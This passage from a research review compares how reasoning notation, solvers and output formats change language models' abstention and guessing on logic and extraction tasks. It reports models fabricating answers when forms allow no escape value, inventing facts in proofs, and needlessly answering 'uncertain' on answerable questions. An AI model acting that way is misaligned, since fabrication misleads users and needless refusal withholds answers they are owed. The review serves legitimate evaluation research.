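Kazemi and colleagues tested their backward-searching system, LAMBADA, on PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022. On ProofWriter questions that needed up to five steps and included unknown claims, its accuracy was 44% higher than that of free text, in relative terms. The breakdown of errors in the paper's appendix shows that free text was more biased towards answering "unknown" than LAMBADA was, and that many of its errors were on claims that could be proved or disproved. This suggests that the model was not guessing on the unknown claims in free text, although the gap in accuracy was smaller without them.

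Kazemi and colleagues also checked free-text proofs by hand, using five-step questions from a version of the test without unknown claims. Of the proofs for 50 questions that the model had labelled correctly, only 28% were valid. In 48% of cases, the model had made up a fact or a rule, often as a shortcut to the right label. This may mean that a model that can't find a proof answers "unknown" if that's allowed and otherwise invents a proof. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the two versions of the test used different worked examples.

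Canoğlu and Qara found that newer models were similarly too cautious. They asked each model to write a proof as a structured list of steps, citing the premises for each step, and then give a verdict. On ProverQA, where the questions take six to nine steps, the models answered Uncertain 47.4% of the time, although this was the correct label for only about a third of the questions. The models had often derived useful facts but stopped before reaching the conclusion.

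Their remedy uses Prover9 to remove abstentions:

1. The model writes its proof steps and a verdict.

2. The prover checks each step separately and keeps those that follow from the premises they cite.

3. If the model's verdict was True or False, it stands. If it was Uncertain, the prover tries to prove the claim, and then its negation, from the original premises and the surviving steps. The verdict changes only if one of these attempts succeeds.

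Across four test sets and five models, this method corrected 326 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. Accuracy on ProverQA rose from 65.0% to 78.8%, and accuracy on FOLIO averaged 88.4%, well above both free text and LINC. The method never changes a True or False verdict, so it does not correct guesses. LINC uses the same prover but produces more Uncertain verdicts than free text does, so adding a prover can increase or decrease abstention, depending on how the developer uses it.

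Models may guess in some tests and abstain too much in others because the questions differ. FOLIO is about platypuses, books and politicians, so a model has background knowledge that can suggest an answer. ProofWriter and ProverQA involve longer proofs, and the easiest way to fail at a long proof is to give up. GPT-4 also gave up in two of its attempts at a FOLIO question, deciding that there wasn't enough information. To show that a Greyhound is not a Boeing 707, it had to assume the opposite and follow the consequences through all five premises to a contradiction. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies varied the length of the proof and the familiarity of the subject separately.

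### Confidence across repeated attempts

Even when a model answers every question, a developer can use a confidence score for each answer to withhold the doubtful ones. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, asked whether programs make these scores more reliable. They had four models attempt each question ten times, in free text and with programs, and measured confidence in an answer as the share of attempts that produced it. If seven of the ten attempts gave the same answer, the confidence in it was 70%.

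They then sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one group, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, and n is the total number of answers. A model that was always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20. Each cell below gives the error for free text first and for programs second, so lower is better:

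| | GSM8K | GSM8K Hard | Object counting | Repeat copy | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.19 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.09 / 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.05 |

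Programs had the lower error in 15 of the 20 comparisons, including all ten with OpenAI models (the first two rows) but only five of the ten with LLaMA models. Programs were also more accurate in nearly every case, which could by itself improve calibration, so Kabra and colleagues controlled for accuracy statistically. After this adjustment, programs still had an advantage of about 0.10 with the OpenAI models but none with the LLaMA models.

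They connect the result to how varied the attempts were. Most of the programs set up some variables, calculated a result and returned it, so ten programs tended to look alike and give fewer different answers than ten passages of prose. In almost every comparison, the format with more uniform attempts was also better calibrated.

But calibration suffers when the programs are too similar. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When LLaMA2-70B wrote programs to solve GSM8K problems, its calibration error was 0.07 at a temperature of 1.0, 0.036 at 0.5, and 0.257 at 0.1. At 0.1, the ten programs were nearly identical, so they agreed whether or not they were right, and the model was right only 58% of the time.

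This is a problem for unanswerable questions, which Kabra and colleagues didn't test. Ten programs for Paige's homework could easily all print 11, and with 100% agreement, no confidence threshold would stop the answer. Repeated attempts reveal mistakes that a model makes only some of the time, but it may treat an unanswerable question as answerable every time.

### Which part of the pipeline is responsible?

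These comparisons leave little doubt that pipelines differ in how often they abstain and how often their answers are right. They can't show which component causes the difference, because several changed at once. Some of the same papers also report tests of individual components, which give slightly more evidence about the cause.

Ye and colleagues tried a version in which code-davinci-002 wrote the formulas as usual and then solved them itself, in prose. These are the accuracies, in percent:

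| | GSM-SYS | GSM | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Formulas, solved by the model in prose | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Formulas, solved by the solver | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

On GSM-SYS and CLUTRR, writing formulas first accounts for about a third of the improvement over free text, and the solver accounts for the rest. On GSM, nearly all of the improvement comes from the solver. When the researchers looked at 40 questions from each set that only the solver got right, the model's mistakes on GSM-SYS were mostly in planning the solution (72.5%), and the rest were in arithmetic. For the version in which the model writes formulas and then solves them in prose, they report only accuracy. They don't report how often the model noticed that its formulas were contradictory or ambiguous, which is the number that matters most for abstention.

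Olausson and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the model wrote the logical formulas and then chose the label itself. This was no better than answering directly, and it hardly changed which mistakes GPT-4 made. For each pair of methods, they took the FOLIO questions that at least one method got wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. This overlap was 52% to 56% among the three methods in which GPT-4 chose the label (directly, after free text or after formulas), and 14% to 22% between any of these and the prover pipeline.

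So running the formulas, not just writing them, changed the errors. The test puts formulas at a slight disadvantage, though, because the model had to choose a label right after writing them, without first reasoning about what they implied.

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether the order of reasoning explained LAMBADA's advantage by having the model write its proofs backwards in prose, from the claim to the facts. When unknown claims were included, the model did worse this way than with ordinary free text. LAMBADA's advantage seems to come from a program that tracks the search and decides when to stop.

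Making several attempts at each question also reduces how often a pipeline returns no answer. In LINC, 13% of GPT-4's translations contained syntax errors, but only 2% of its final verdicts on FOLIO were errors, because the pipeline discards failed attempts and takes a vote among the rest. Bansal and colleagues did the same, and about 17% of their LINC translations failed. A developer who ran either pipeline only once per question to save money would get no answer much more often, even with the same model, notation and prover.

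## Experiments that change the notation but not the executor

A model can write a program or a set of formulas and work out the answer itself, without an interpreter or solver. If notation alone made models more cautious, they would abstain more often when reasoning this way than when reasoning in prose. A direct test would give one model a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, change only the notation of its reasoning, and count the abstentions. No published experiment seems to have done this. Ye and colleagues' version without a solver comes close, but they reported only its accuracy. Most of the other studies also report little besides accuracy, and some change how the question is written rather than how the model reasons.

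### One program, two executors

The cleanest separation of notation from execution comes from Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They gave six models the same problems under three conditions:

1. **Prose:** the model reasons in ordinary language, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
2. **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program, traces through it in its head, so to speak, and gives an answer.
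3. **Executed code:** Python runs that same program.

Moving from prose to simulated code changes the notation and leaves the model as executor. Moving from simulated to executed code changes only the executor. The 1,113 problems covered 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks, and each model attempted every problem three times. These are the accuracies, in percent:

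| | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| All six | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |

Writing code instead of prose made almost no difference unless Python ran the code. The average gap between prose and simulated code was 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), while running the code added 31.47 points.

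But accuracy doesn't measure abstention. Every problem had one correct answer, so "I don't know" would have scored the same as a wrong answer. A model might get 17 of 100 problems right in prose and guess on the other 83. If it also got 17 right with simulated code but abstained on 40 of the rest, its accuracy would be the same, but its behaviour would be much better. The experiment can't distinguish that model from one that guesses on 83 problems in both notations.

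A model usually has to work through some cases to notice that a question has two possible answers, or none. If writing a program doesn't help the model work through a sorting problem, it probably doesn't help much with those cases either. This analogy is a reason to doubt that code makes gaps easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether a model that has noticed a gap is more likely to report it in code.

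The comparison also gives a rough idea of what happens when a model answers in place of a failed program. Let C be the event that Python returns the right answer. Let *e* be the chance that the model's simulation is wrong when Python is right, and *r* the chance that it is right when Python isn't. Then:

accuracy gained by running the code = P(C) × *e* − P(not C) × *r*

The first term was 33.08 points and the second was 1.61. Since Python failed to answer correctly about 51% of the time, *r* was only about 3%. Roughly 30% of Python's failures were syntax errors, crashes while running or timeouts, and the rest were wrong answers. If the 3% also holds for the crashes, nearly all of them replaced wrong answers. In that case, a developer would do better to accept no answer than to ask the model what the program would have printed, though asking it to fix the program might work better than either.

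Tong and colleagues also argue theoretically that code should be at least as good as prose. They treat a prose explanation as everything that matters in the code plus extra wording that carries no information about the answer. This is reasonable for sorting a list but doubtful for Paige's homework, where the extra wording might be the only sign that the model had made an assumption.

As a check, models translated programs back into prose, then received the translations along with the questions. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that with the original prose. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the translated version did worse at every prompt setting, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. A test on problems that all have answers can't show whether the translation would preserve a warning that something is missing.

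Two newer models gave different results on a smaller set of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code, which fits the earlier pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these percentages cover only 330, 158 and 138 outputs. The apparent 21-point gain from notation alone depends on leaving out the missing outputs. If they count as failures, the scores become 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and prose scores highest. A missing output could be a malformed reply, a program that ran out of space or a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. Only the last is a deliberate abstention, and excluding all three kinds hides that difference.

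### When the space for reasoning runs out

A similar problem affects *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026), which compared code and prose under tight length limits. The study first measured how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model used with no limit, then allowed it only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. In one condition the model could reason only in executable code, and in another only in prose comments. Other conditions allowed both, neither, or an ordinary chain of thought.

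When limited to 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43% of problems from AIME, an American maths competition, when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in prose. At 50%, it solved 47% in code and still none in prose. Su and colleagues suggest that half-finished code still conveys a plan, because a partial loop shows that something repeats, while a half-finished sentence may convey very little. Grok 4.1 scored 90% in both notations at the 30% limit.

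Neither result isolates the effect of notation, since the code-only answers came from running the code. The prose score of zero is also ambiguous, because Gemini may have given a wrong answer every time, or its replies may have ended before they reached an answer. The second seems at least as likely, because at the 10% limit the same model solved 67% of the problems with no written reasoning, compared with 17% with an ordinary chain of thought. Su and colleagues instead favour the explanation that a model left with unfinished reasoning invents an ending that contradicts it. Both outcomes score zero, although a user would get no answer in one case and a confident wrong answer in the other.

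The scores are also imprecise. Judging by the percentages, each is based on about 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by more than three points.

### Logical notation without a solver

The best evidence that notation can reduce guessing comes from Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*. They showed models worked examples in a notation that looks like a program but that no interpreter ever runs. The model numbers the rules, keeps a list of known facts called `KB` (for "knowledge base"), adds each new conclusion to it, and finally checks the claim against the list. A short invented example, in which Rule 1 is that quiet people are round, would go like this:

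```
KB = {Fred is quiet}
F(KB(Fred is quiet), Rule1) => Fred is round
KB = {Fred is quiet, Fred is round}
Validate(Fred is kind, KB) = Uncertain
```

They compared this with ordinary free text on 600 ProofWriter questions that needed five steps, and on 204 questions from FOLIO. Accuracies are in percent:

| | ProofWriter: prose | ProofWriter: symbols | FOLIO: prose | FOLIO: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
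| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | 68.7 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 65.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's labels on ProofWriter with the correct ones. The model improved on all three labels, but mainly by calling fewer Uncertain claims True or False, so its abstention recall rose without a solver. This is the closest result to the missing direct test, and it favours the idea that notation matters.

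The symbolic examples differed from the prose ones in procedure as well as notation. They required the model to list what it knew after every step and to stop when no rule could add anything new. Nguyen and colleagues found that free text sometimes went in circles or kept drawing conclusions with no clear stopping point, and that the running list of facts helped prevent this. Kazemi and colleagues saw much the same problem. A prose prompt could include a stopping rule ("list every fact you have, and stop when the list no longer grows"), but nobody seems to have compared the symbols with such a prompt.

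The prose baseline was also weak. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-8B did slightly better without written reasoning (60.0%) than with prose reasoning.

Results from simpler formula prompts support the view that the procedure accounts for most of the benefit. Olausson and colleagues had models write formulas and then pick a label, which did not help, even on ProofWriter. Nguyen and colleagues' notation, which did help, also recorded what followed from the premises.

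Bansal and colleagues tried the same formulas-then-label prompt on the 81 FOLIO questions with implausible nouns. Averaged over their five models, accuracy was about 62% for direct answers, 75% for formulas and 80% for prose. Writing either formulas or prose before answering made the models harder to mislead. These averages don't show how many of the avoided mistakes were guesses on Uncertain questions.

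The symbolic notation brought no gain on FOLIO, probably because it kept models closer to the premises. In a question about the tennis player Novak Djokovic, models reasoning in free text tended to add that he is famous and an athlete, which the premises didn't state, while models using the symbolic notation applied only the rules they were given. FOLIO's answer key sometimes depends on such background knowledge, so adding it can raise the score. Someone checking a contract might still prefer reasoning that stays within the premises.

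### Changing the notation of the question

A developer could also leave the model's reasoning alone and rewrite the question in logic. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, did this with FOLIO. One of their notations was CLIF, the Common Logic Interchange Format, which keeps much of the vocabulary of English:

```
forall x (has(x, flu) implies has(x, influenza))
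```

Two small Google models, Flan-T5-small and Flan-T5-large, were each fine-tuned on 800 examples to label conclusions True, False or Unknown. They were then tested on 203 questions, and the correct answer to 69 of these was Unknown. Separate versions of each model received the questions in prose, in the logic notation CLIF, or in both.

The results for each label were mixed:

- On True conclusions, CLIF alone was the least accurate input at both model sizes.
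- On False conclusions, CLIF alone beat the combination with the larger model.
- On Unknown conclusions, the combination was the most accurate at both sizes in one part of the analysis, but another part describes it as tied with prose for the larger model.

Abi Akl and colleagues call this pattern "conservative" and suggest that CLIF, alone or with prose, might help with models that make up answers instead of abstaining.

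That reading depends on what "conservative" means. A model that answers True less often may be answering False instead, which is just as definite. The larger model partly did this when it received both notations. When it mislabelled a True conclusion, it tended to choose False rather than Unknown, and it was also more likely than the prose version to label Unknown conclusions False. The combination may have found more of the Unknown cases, but some of its apparent caution was a bias towards answering False.

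Even a clear gain on Unknown would be hard to apply to reasoning formats, because the models read CLIF but only chose labels, without writing any intermediate work. The CLIF text also came from formulas that experts had written for FOLIO, so the models never had to translate the English themselves, which is the step where the solver pipelines lost most of their information.

The best notation overall also depended on the model and the data. On a related set with longer proofs, the larger model's F1 score was 0.69 with prose, 0.51 with CLIF and 0.49 with both together, though this test had only 61 questions. Gemma 2 2B, a small model with no fine-tuning, did not exceed an F1 of 0.32 on FOLIO in any notation, which is too low to conclude much about caution.

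### Too many abstentions in prose

If prose in general encouraged guessing, models that reason in prose would answer "uncertain" too rarely. Qwen2.5 7B did so on FOLIO, but *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models answered "uncertain" too often on a different test. An update to the paper shows the same pattern in GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

JustLogic is a set of machine-made logic puzzles. A program builds an argument from standard steps, such as "if p then q; p; therefore q", and replaces the letters with unrelated sentences about the world. One puzzle connects relics, barking dogs and the phosphorus in fertilizer. The model has to say whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given the resulting paragraph. Background knowledge is almost useless. Without the paragraphs, GPT-4 scored 33.7%, about chance, compared with 40.0% on FOLIO without the premises.

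Uncertain was the right label for 34.9% of the 1,050 test questions. The table covers the six models that answered all of them. The last column follows from the published rates:

| | Accuracy | Answered Uncertain | Answered Uncertain when correct | Answered Uncertain when there was an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 43.0% | 95.6% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.4% | 93.7% | 20% |
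| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 55.3% | 92.9% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6% | 56.3% | 96.2% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8% | 35.0% | 67.8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 67.7% | 94.3% | 53% |

GPT-4o-mini abstained on more than half of the questions that had an answer. GPT-5.5 did far better, but nearly all of its mistakes on those questions were also needless abstentions. Of the ten models in the full study, only Llama 3 8B didn't overuse the abstention label, and it was not especially good at choosing when to use it.

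Longer arguments seem to make this worse. On a smaller version of the test, OpenAI's o1 answered Uncertain to nine of the ten questions with the longest arguments. This fits the earlier suggestion that models tend to abandon long proofs.

Chen and colleagues report a flaw in their puzzles. For True and False questions, the statement or its opposite always occurs in the paragraph, but for Uncertain questions the program took the statement from elsewhere. A rule that checks only whether the statement's words appear in the paragraph can therefore tell Uncertain questions from the rest 89% of the time, or 98% if it can use the program's record of which sentence is which. The high scores in the fourth column may come largely from this shortcut rather than from logic.

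The flaw can't easily explain the last column, though. A model that relied on the shortcut would choose True or False because the statement was in the paragraph, so the needless abstentions happened despite the flaw. JustLogic is therefore decent evidence that reasoning in prose doesn't always lead to guessing, even though it is poor evidence that these models recognize unanswerable questions.

It's less clear why the models answered "uncertain". The instructions define the word to mean that the paragraph neither supports nor contradicts the statement, but a model that fails to follow a seven-step argument may give the same answer because it couldn't find the proof. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026), which gives models premises already written as formulas, tries to prevent this with an instruction in its prompts: "Do not use Unknown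 as a response to uncertainty about your own reasoning."

That makes the label cleaner for a logic test. But the only permitted labels are True, False and Unknown, so a model that follows the instruction can't report that it failed to finish the proof. It must either guess or claim that the premises don't settle the question.

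## Experiments that change which answers the output allows

A model can reason carefully and still be unable to give an honest answer because the output format doesn't allow one, as with the marble form whose answer field accepts only whole numbers. To measure the effect of such a restriction, a researcher has to keep the question and evidence the same and change only the answers the model may return.

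Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, did this with questions whose evidence is missing. Some inputs are social media posts that show, say, 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply, and the model has to describe how people reacted. Others are support tickets for phone calls that nobody transcribed, and the model has to report the customer's mood, complaints and words. Each model answered in three ways:

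1. In two to four sentences of prose, where it could simply say that there was no evidence.
2. In a JSON form where every field accepted an escape value, either "insufficient evidence" or `null`.
3. In a JSON form with required fields and no escape value. For the posts, the model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a typical quote.

For the sentiment field, the two forms differ by a single entry. In simplified form, the permitted values are:

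```
With an escape value: positive, negative, mixed, insufficient_evidence
Without one:          positive, negative, mixed
```

The table gives the percentage of outputs about the social media posts that made something up:

| | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
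| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

Switching GPT-5.5 from prose to JSON made no real difference to whether it fabricated an answer, as long as the form included a value for abstaining. When the form lacked that value, the model reported in all 40 attempts that opinion was "mixed" and listed themes from replies it had never seen.

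Most of the open models made things up in prose too, so the forms couldn't make them much worse. The escape value didn't help them much. Gemma 4 26B did fabricate less often with the escape value than in prose, so Usman overstates the result in writing that all nine ignored it.

The Claude models behaved differently from GPT-5.5 and from each other. Sonnet fabricated at least 90% of the time in every condition. Haiku fabricated more than half the time in the first two conditions but never when the fields were required, because it refused to fill in the form all 40 times and explained why in prose. Perhaps missing evidence is harder to overlook when a form allows no honest answer. Opus rarely fabricated, and it refused to fill in the form with required fields in 39 of 53 attempts.

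Usman proposes two measures. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of outputs that give concrete values for unanswerable fields when the form has no escape value. The escape utilization rate is 100% minus the fabrication rate when the form has an escape value. GPT-5.5 scores 100% on both, while Sonnet scores 90% on the first and 10% on the second. Because the second measure is calculated by subtraction, a reply that broke the form without inventing anything would also count as using the escape value.

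### Which fields get invented answers

When the fields in the support-ticket form were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood on all 20 tickets, complaints on three and a quote on none. The mood field accepted only entries from a fixed list, so the model read "priority: high, prior contacts: 3" and chose "frustrated". The quote field accepted any text, so the model wrote that no quote was available. A developer who can add only a few escape values should therefore start with the fixed lists.

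None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any condition, even though Sonnet had invented crowd reactions 90% of the time. Usman suggests that models may learn in training that attributing invented words to one person is worse than summarizing a crowd. The ticket form also calls for a verbatim quote, which makes the missing evidence more obvious. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

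Refusing causes a practical problem, which Usman calls the "refusal tax". A program that expects JSON will treat Haiku's honest explanation as an error. An evaluator who discards malformed outputs would also discard all 40 of Haiku's refusals and record no abstentions for a model that abstained every time. Opus did better on the tickets by returning valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could at least read and log. On the posts, only GPT-5.5 with an escape value avoided both fabricating answers and breaking the required format.

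*PhantomFill* has one author, covers two domains, and has only 20 to 53 attempts behind each of these rates. Even 40 fabrications in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 91%. Usman also accessed the commercial models through coding tools that may add hidden instructions. The definition of fabrication is strict, since 12,400 likes are some evidence that people liked a post. None of this undermines the main finding that GPT-5.5's rate went from 0% to 100% on the same posts.

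### Forms that developers use

A form with no escape value is easy to create by accident. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* explains that every field in a form must be marked as required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow `null`. It warns that a model will always try to follow the form, which "can result in hallucinations" if the input is unrelated to it. The service's separate channel for refusals is for safety refusals, not missing information.

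Some instructions even tell the model to invent an entry. A prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, tells the model to use the first entry in the list if a required value is missing and the form gives no default. If the first entry for sentiment were "positive", the model would report a missing sentiment as "positive", and readers of the output couldn't tell it from a real finding.

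Small open models seem to fill in missing values without such encouragement. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025), models with up to 3 billion parameters found at least 93% of the values that were in the documents, but between 57% and 85% of the values they returned were wrong. The study attributes these errors to models producing plausible values for absent information. It has no prose condition, so how much the form contributed to the errors is unknown.

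*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) offers a way to catch such values. The system prompts the model once to find a particular field and once to list whatever relevant values the document contains. If only the first prompt returns a value, the system lowers its confidence in that value, because the pressure to fill the field may have produced it. For scoring, *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes between a value, an explicit `null` and a field that the model left out. It counts a value as a hallucination if the answer key has `null`, and a missing field as an omission if the key has a value.

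### Forbidding abstention in plain text

A developer can forbid abstention with an instruction alone, without imposing an output format. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, with the instruction "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information." Other tasks tested whether models asked for clarification or found errors in solutions, and the instructions for those tasks forbade these responses.

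Adding these instructions to an otherwise harmless prompt significantly lowered accuracy for eight of the 11 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.4% to 57.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 84.5% to 82.4%. Kumar also threatened the models with shutdown, which had almost no effect by itself. When Kumar combined the threat with the instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, though it did as well as before on answerable ones. The model could still recognize which questions it could answer, but it gave a letter even for most of those it couldn't.

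It's debatable whether this is a failure. A student who leaves no blanks because the teacher forbids them isn't being dishonest, but Kumar counts obeying a similar order as an error. The model is still guessing, however, and a user who sees only the answer letter won't know it was told not to abstain.

The opposite instruction, not to infer sentiment, works less well when the output has required fields. When Usman gave models this instruction on an earlier version of the task, fabrication in prose fell from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, although this test had only ten attempts per model.

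### Enforcing the form

In the experiments described so far, the model could always break the output format. Constrained decoding prevents this by having software block, at each step, every token that the format doesn't allow.

Usman applied it to five open models. They fabricated in at least 98% of attempts without an escape value and in every attempt with one. In about 200 attempts, they used the escape value 12 times for how controversial the post was and never for sentiment, themes or the typical quote. Usman concludes that the models can produce the escape value but won't use it when that would mean not giving an answer. This conclusion is based on two models, Qwen2.5 7B, which used the escape value nine times, and Llama 3.1 8B, which used it three times. All five models also fabricated at least 82% of the time in prose, so they may have had little uncertainty to express.

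Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, ran a better test, using models that did often abstain. Each request came with a list of ten tools, and the model had to name the right one or answer "None" if none was suitable. "None" was always a permitted answer. Lee used each of 200 requests twice, once with a suitable tool in the list and once without. The test covered three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean.

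Constrained decoding changes two things, because it restricts the words a model can use and also makes the model stop early. Lee separated them by adding a condition in which the model could write anything but had to stop after one line. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on requests where "None" was correct:

| | Stopping after one line | Then restricting the words | Both together |
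|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

In four of the six rows, the models correctly abstained much less often under constrained decoding, even though "None" was still available. On requests that did need a tool, accuracy rose in every case, by 10 to 63 points. Overall, the models became more likely to name a tool, whether or not one was suitable.

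In the second row, the overall change is close to zero because two large effects cancel out, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Most of the gain from restricting the words came from making outputs readable. The restriction turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of those responses had contained no readable answer.

Larger models that are allowed to reply in prose also misjudge when to act. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) removed either a detail from the user's request or a tool that the model needed, and checked whether models correctly chose between acting and holding back. GPT-5.4 decided correctly about 80% of the time when the tool was missing and 82% when the detail was missing. Most models did somewhat worse when the tool was missing, perhaps because they had to notice a gap in their own options rather than in the user's request.

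### When an "Unknown" option causes needless abstention

Adding an escape value can also make a model abstain on questions it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, call this "abstention inflation". They took 500 questions each from FOLIO and FLD, a set of machine-made logic puzzles that need up to 20 steps. Every question had a definite answer, half of them True and half False. Three models answered with and without "Unknown" as a third option. All figures are percentages:

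| | FLD: accuracy without option | FLD: accuracy with option | FLD: answered Unknown | FOLIO: accuracy without option | FOLIO: accuracy with option | FOLIO: answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

On average, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. To check whether the reasoning had also got worse, Ling and colleagues used a separate small model to classify each chain of thought by the label it supported. These classifications differed from the correct label 34.4% of the time without the option and 37.0% with it, so the reasoning had barely changed.

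Ling and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered with Unknown and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these questions but declined to.

That conclusion is too strong. If a model had solved some of the questions and guessed the rest at random, 66% accuracy would mean that it had solved only about a third of them. The chains of thought supported the correct label in 40.6% of the needless abstentions and the wrong label in 37.4%. Many of these abstentions probably reflected real doubt.

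The option also prevented mistakes. The published averages imply that wrong answers fell from about 21% to 6% of all questions, and that selective accuracy rose from 79% to 91%. Correct answers fell by 20 points and wrong ones by about 15, so the version with "Unknown" scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times the credit for a correct one, as it often would be for medical or legal questions.

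In another test, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", and the models chose it almost as often. The researchers take this as evidence that models imitate abstention without being uncertain. But one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", which sounds more like expressing doubt in the only way the options allowed.

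The same change had little effect on four-option questions about science, medicine and general knowledge, where models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time, or on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions. GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of the LogiQA questions right but answered "Unknown" to just 5.6%, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. In a True/False logic puzzle, "Unknown" is a substantive answer meaning that the premises don't settle the matter, while a four-option question implies that one of the options is right. This fits the explanations Ling and colleagues got when they asked the models why they had abstained, which cited the question rather than the model's own ability at least 94.6% of the time.

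These results don't mean developers should remove the Unknown option. The models chose it much more often when it was the correct label, so they weren't choosing it indiscriminately. In tests with medical multiple-choice questions, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that an explicit abstention option led to safer abstention and had a much larger effect than altering the questions.

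### What forms do to accuracy

Research on structured output has mostly measured accuracy on questions that have answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study, found that format restrictions made models less accurate. It used forms with one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later examined where the loss comes from, using maths, science and logic questions. For six open models, asking for a structured format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Turning off the enforcement but keeping the instruction therefore removes only the smaller part of the effect. Letting the model answer in free text and reformat the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. For three newer commercial models, the instruction lowered accuracy by almost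 nothing.

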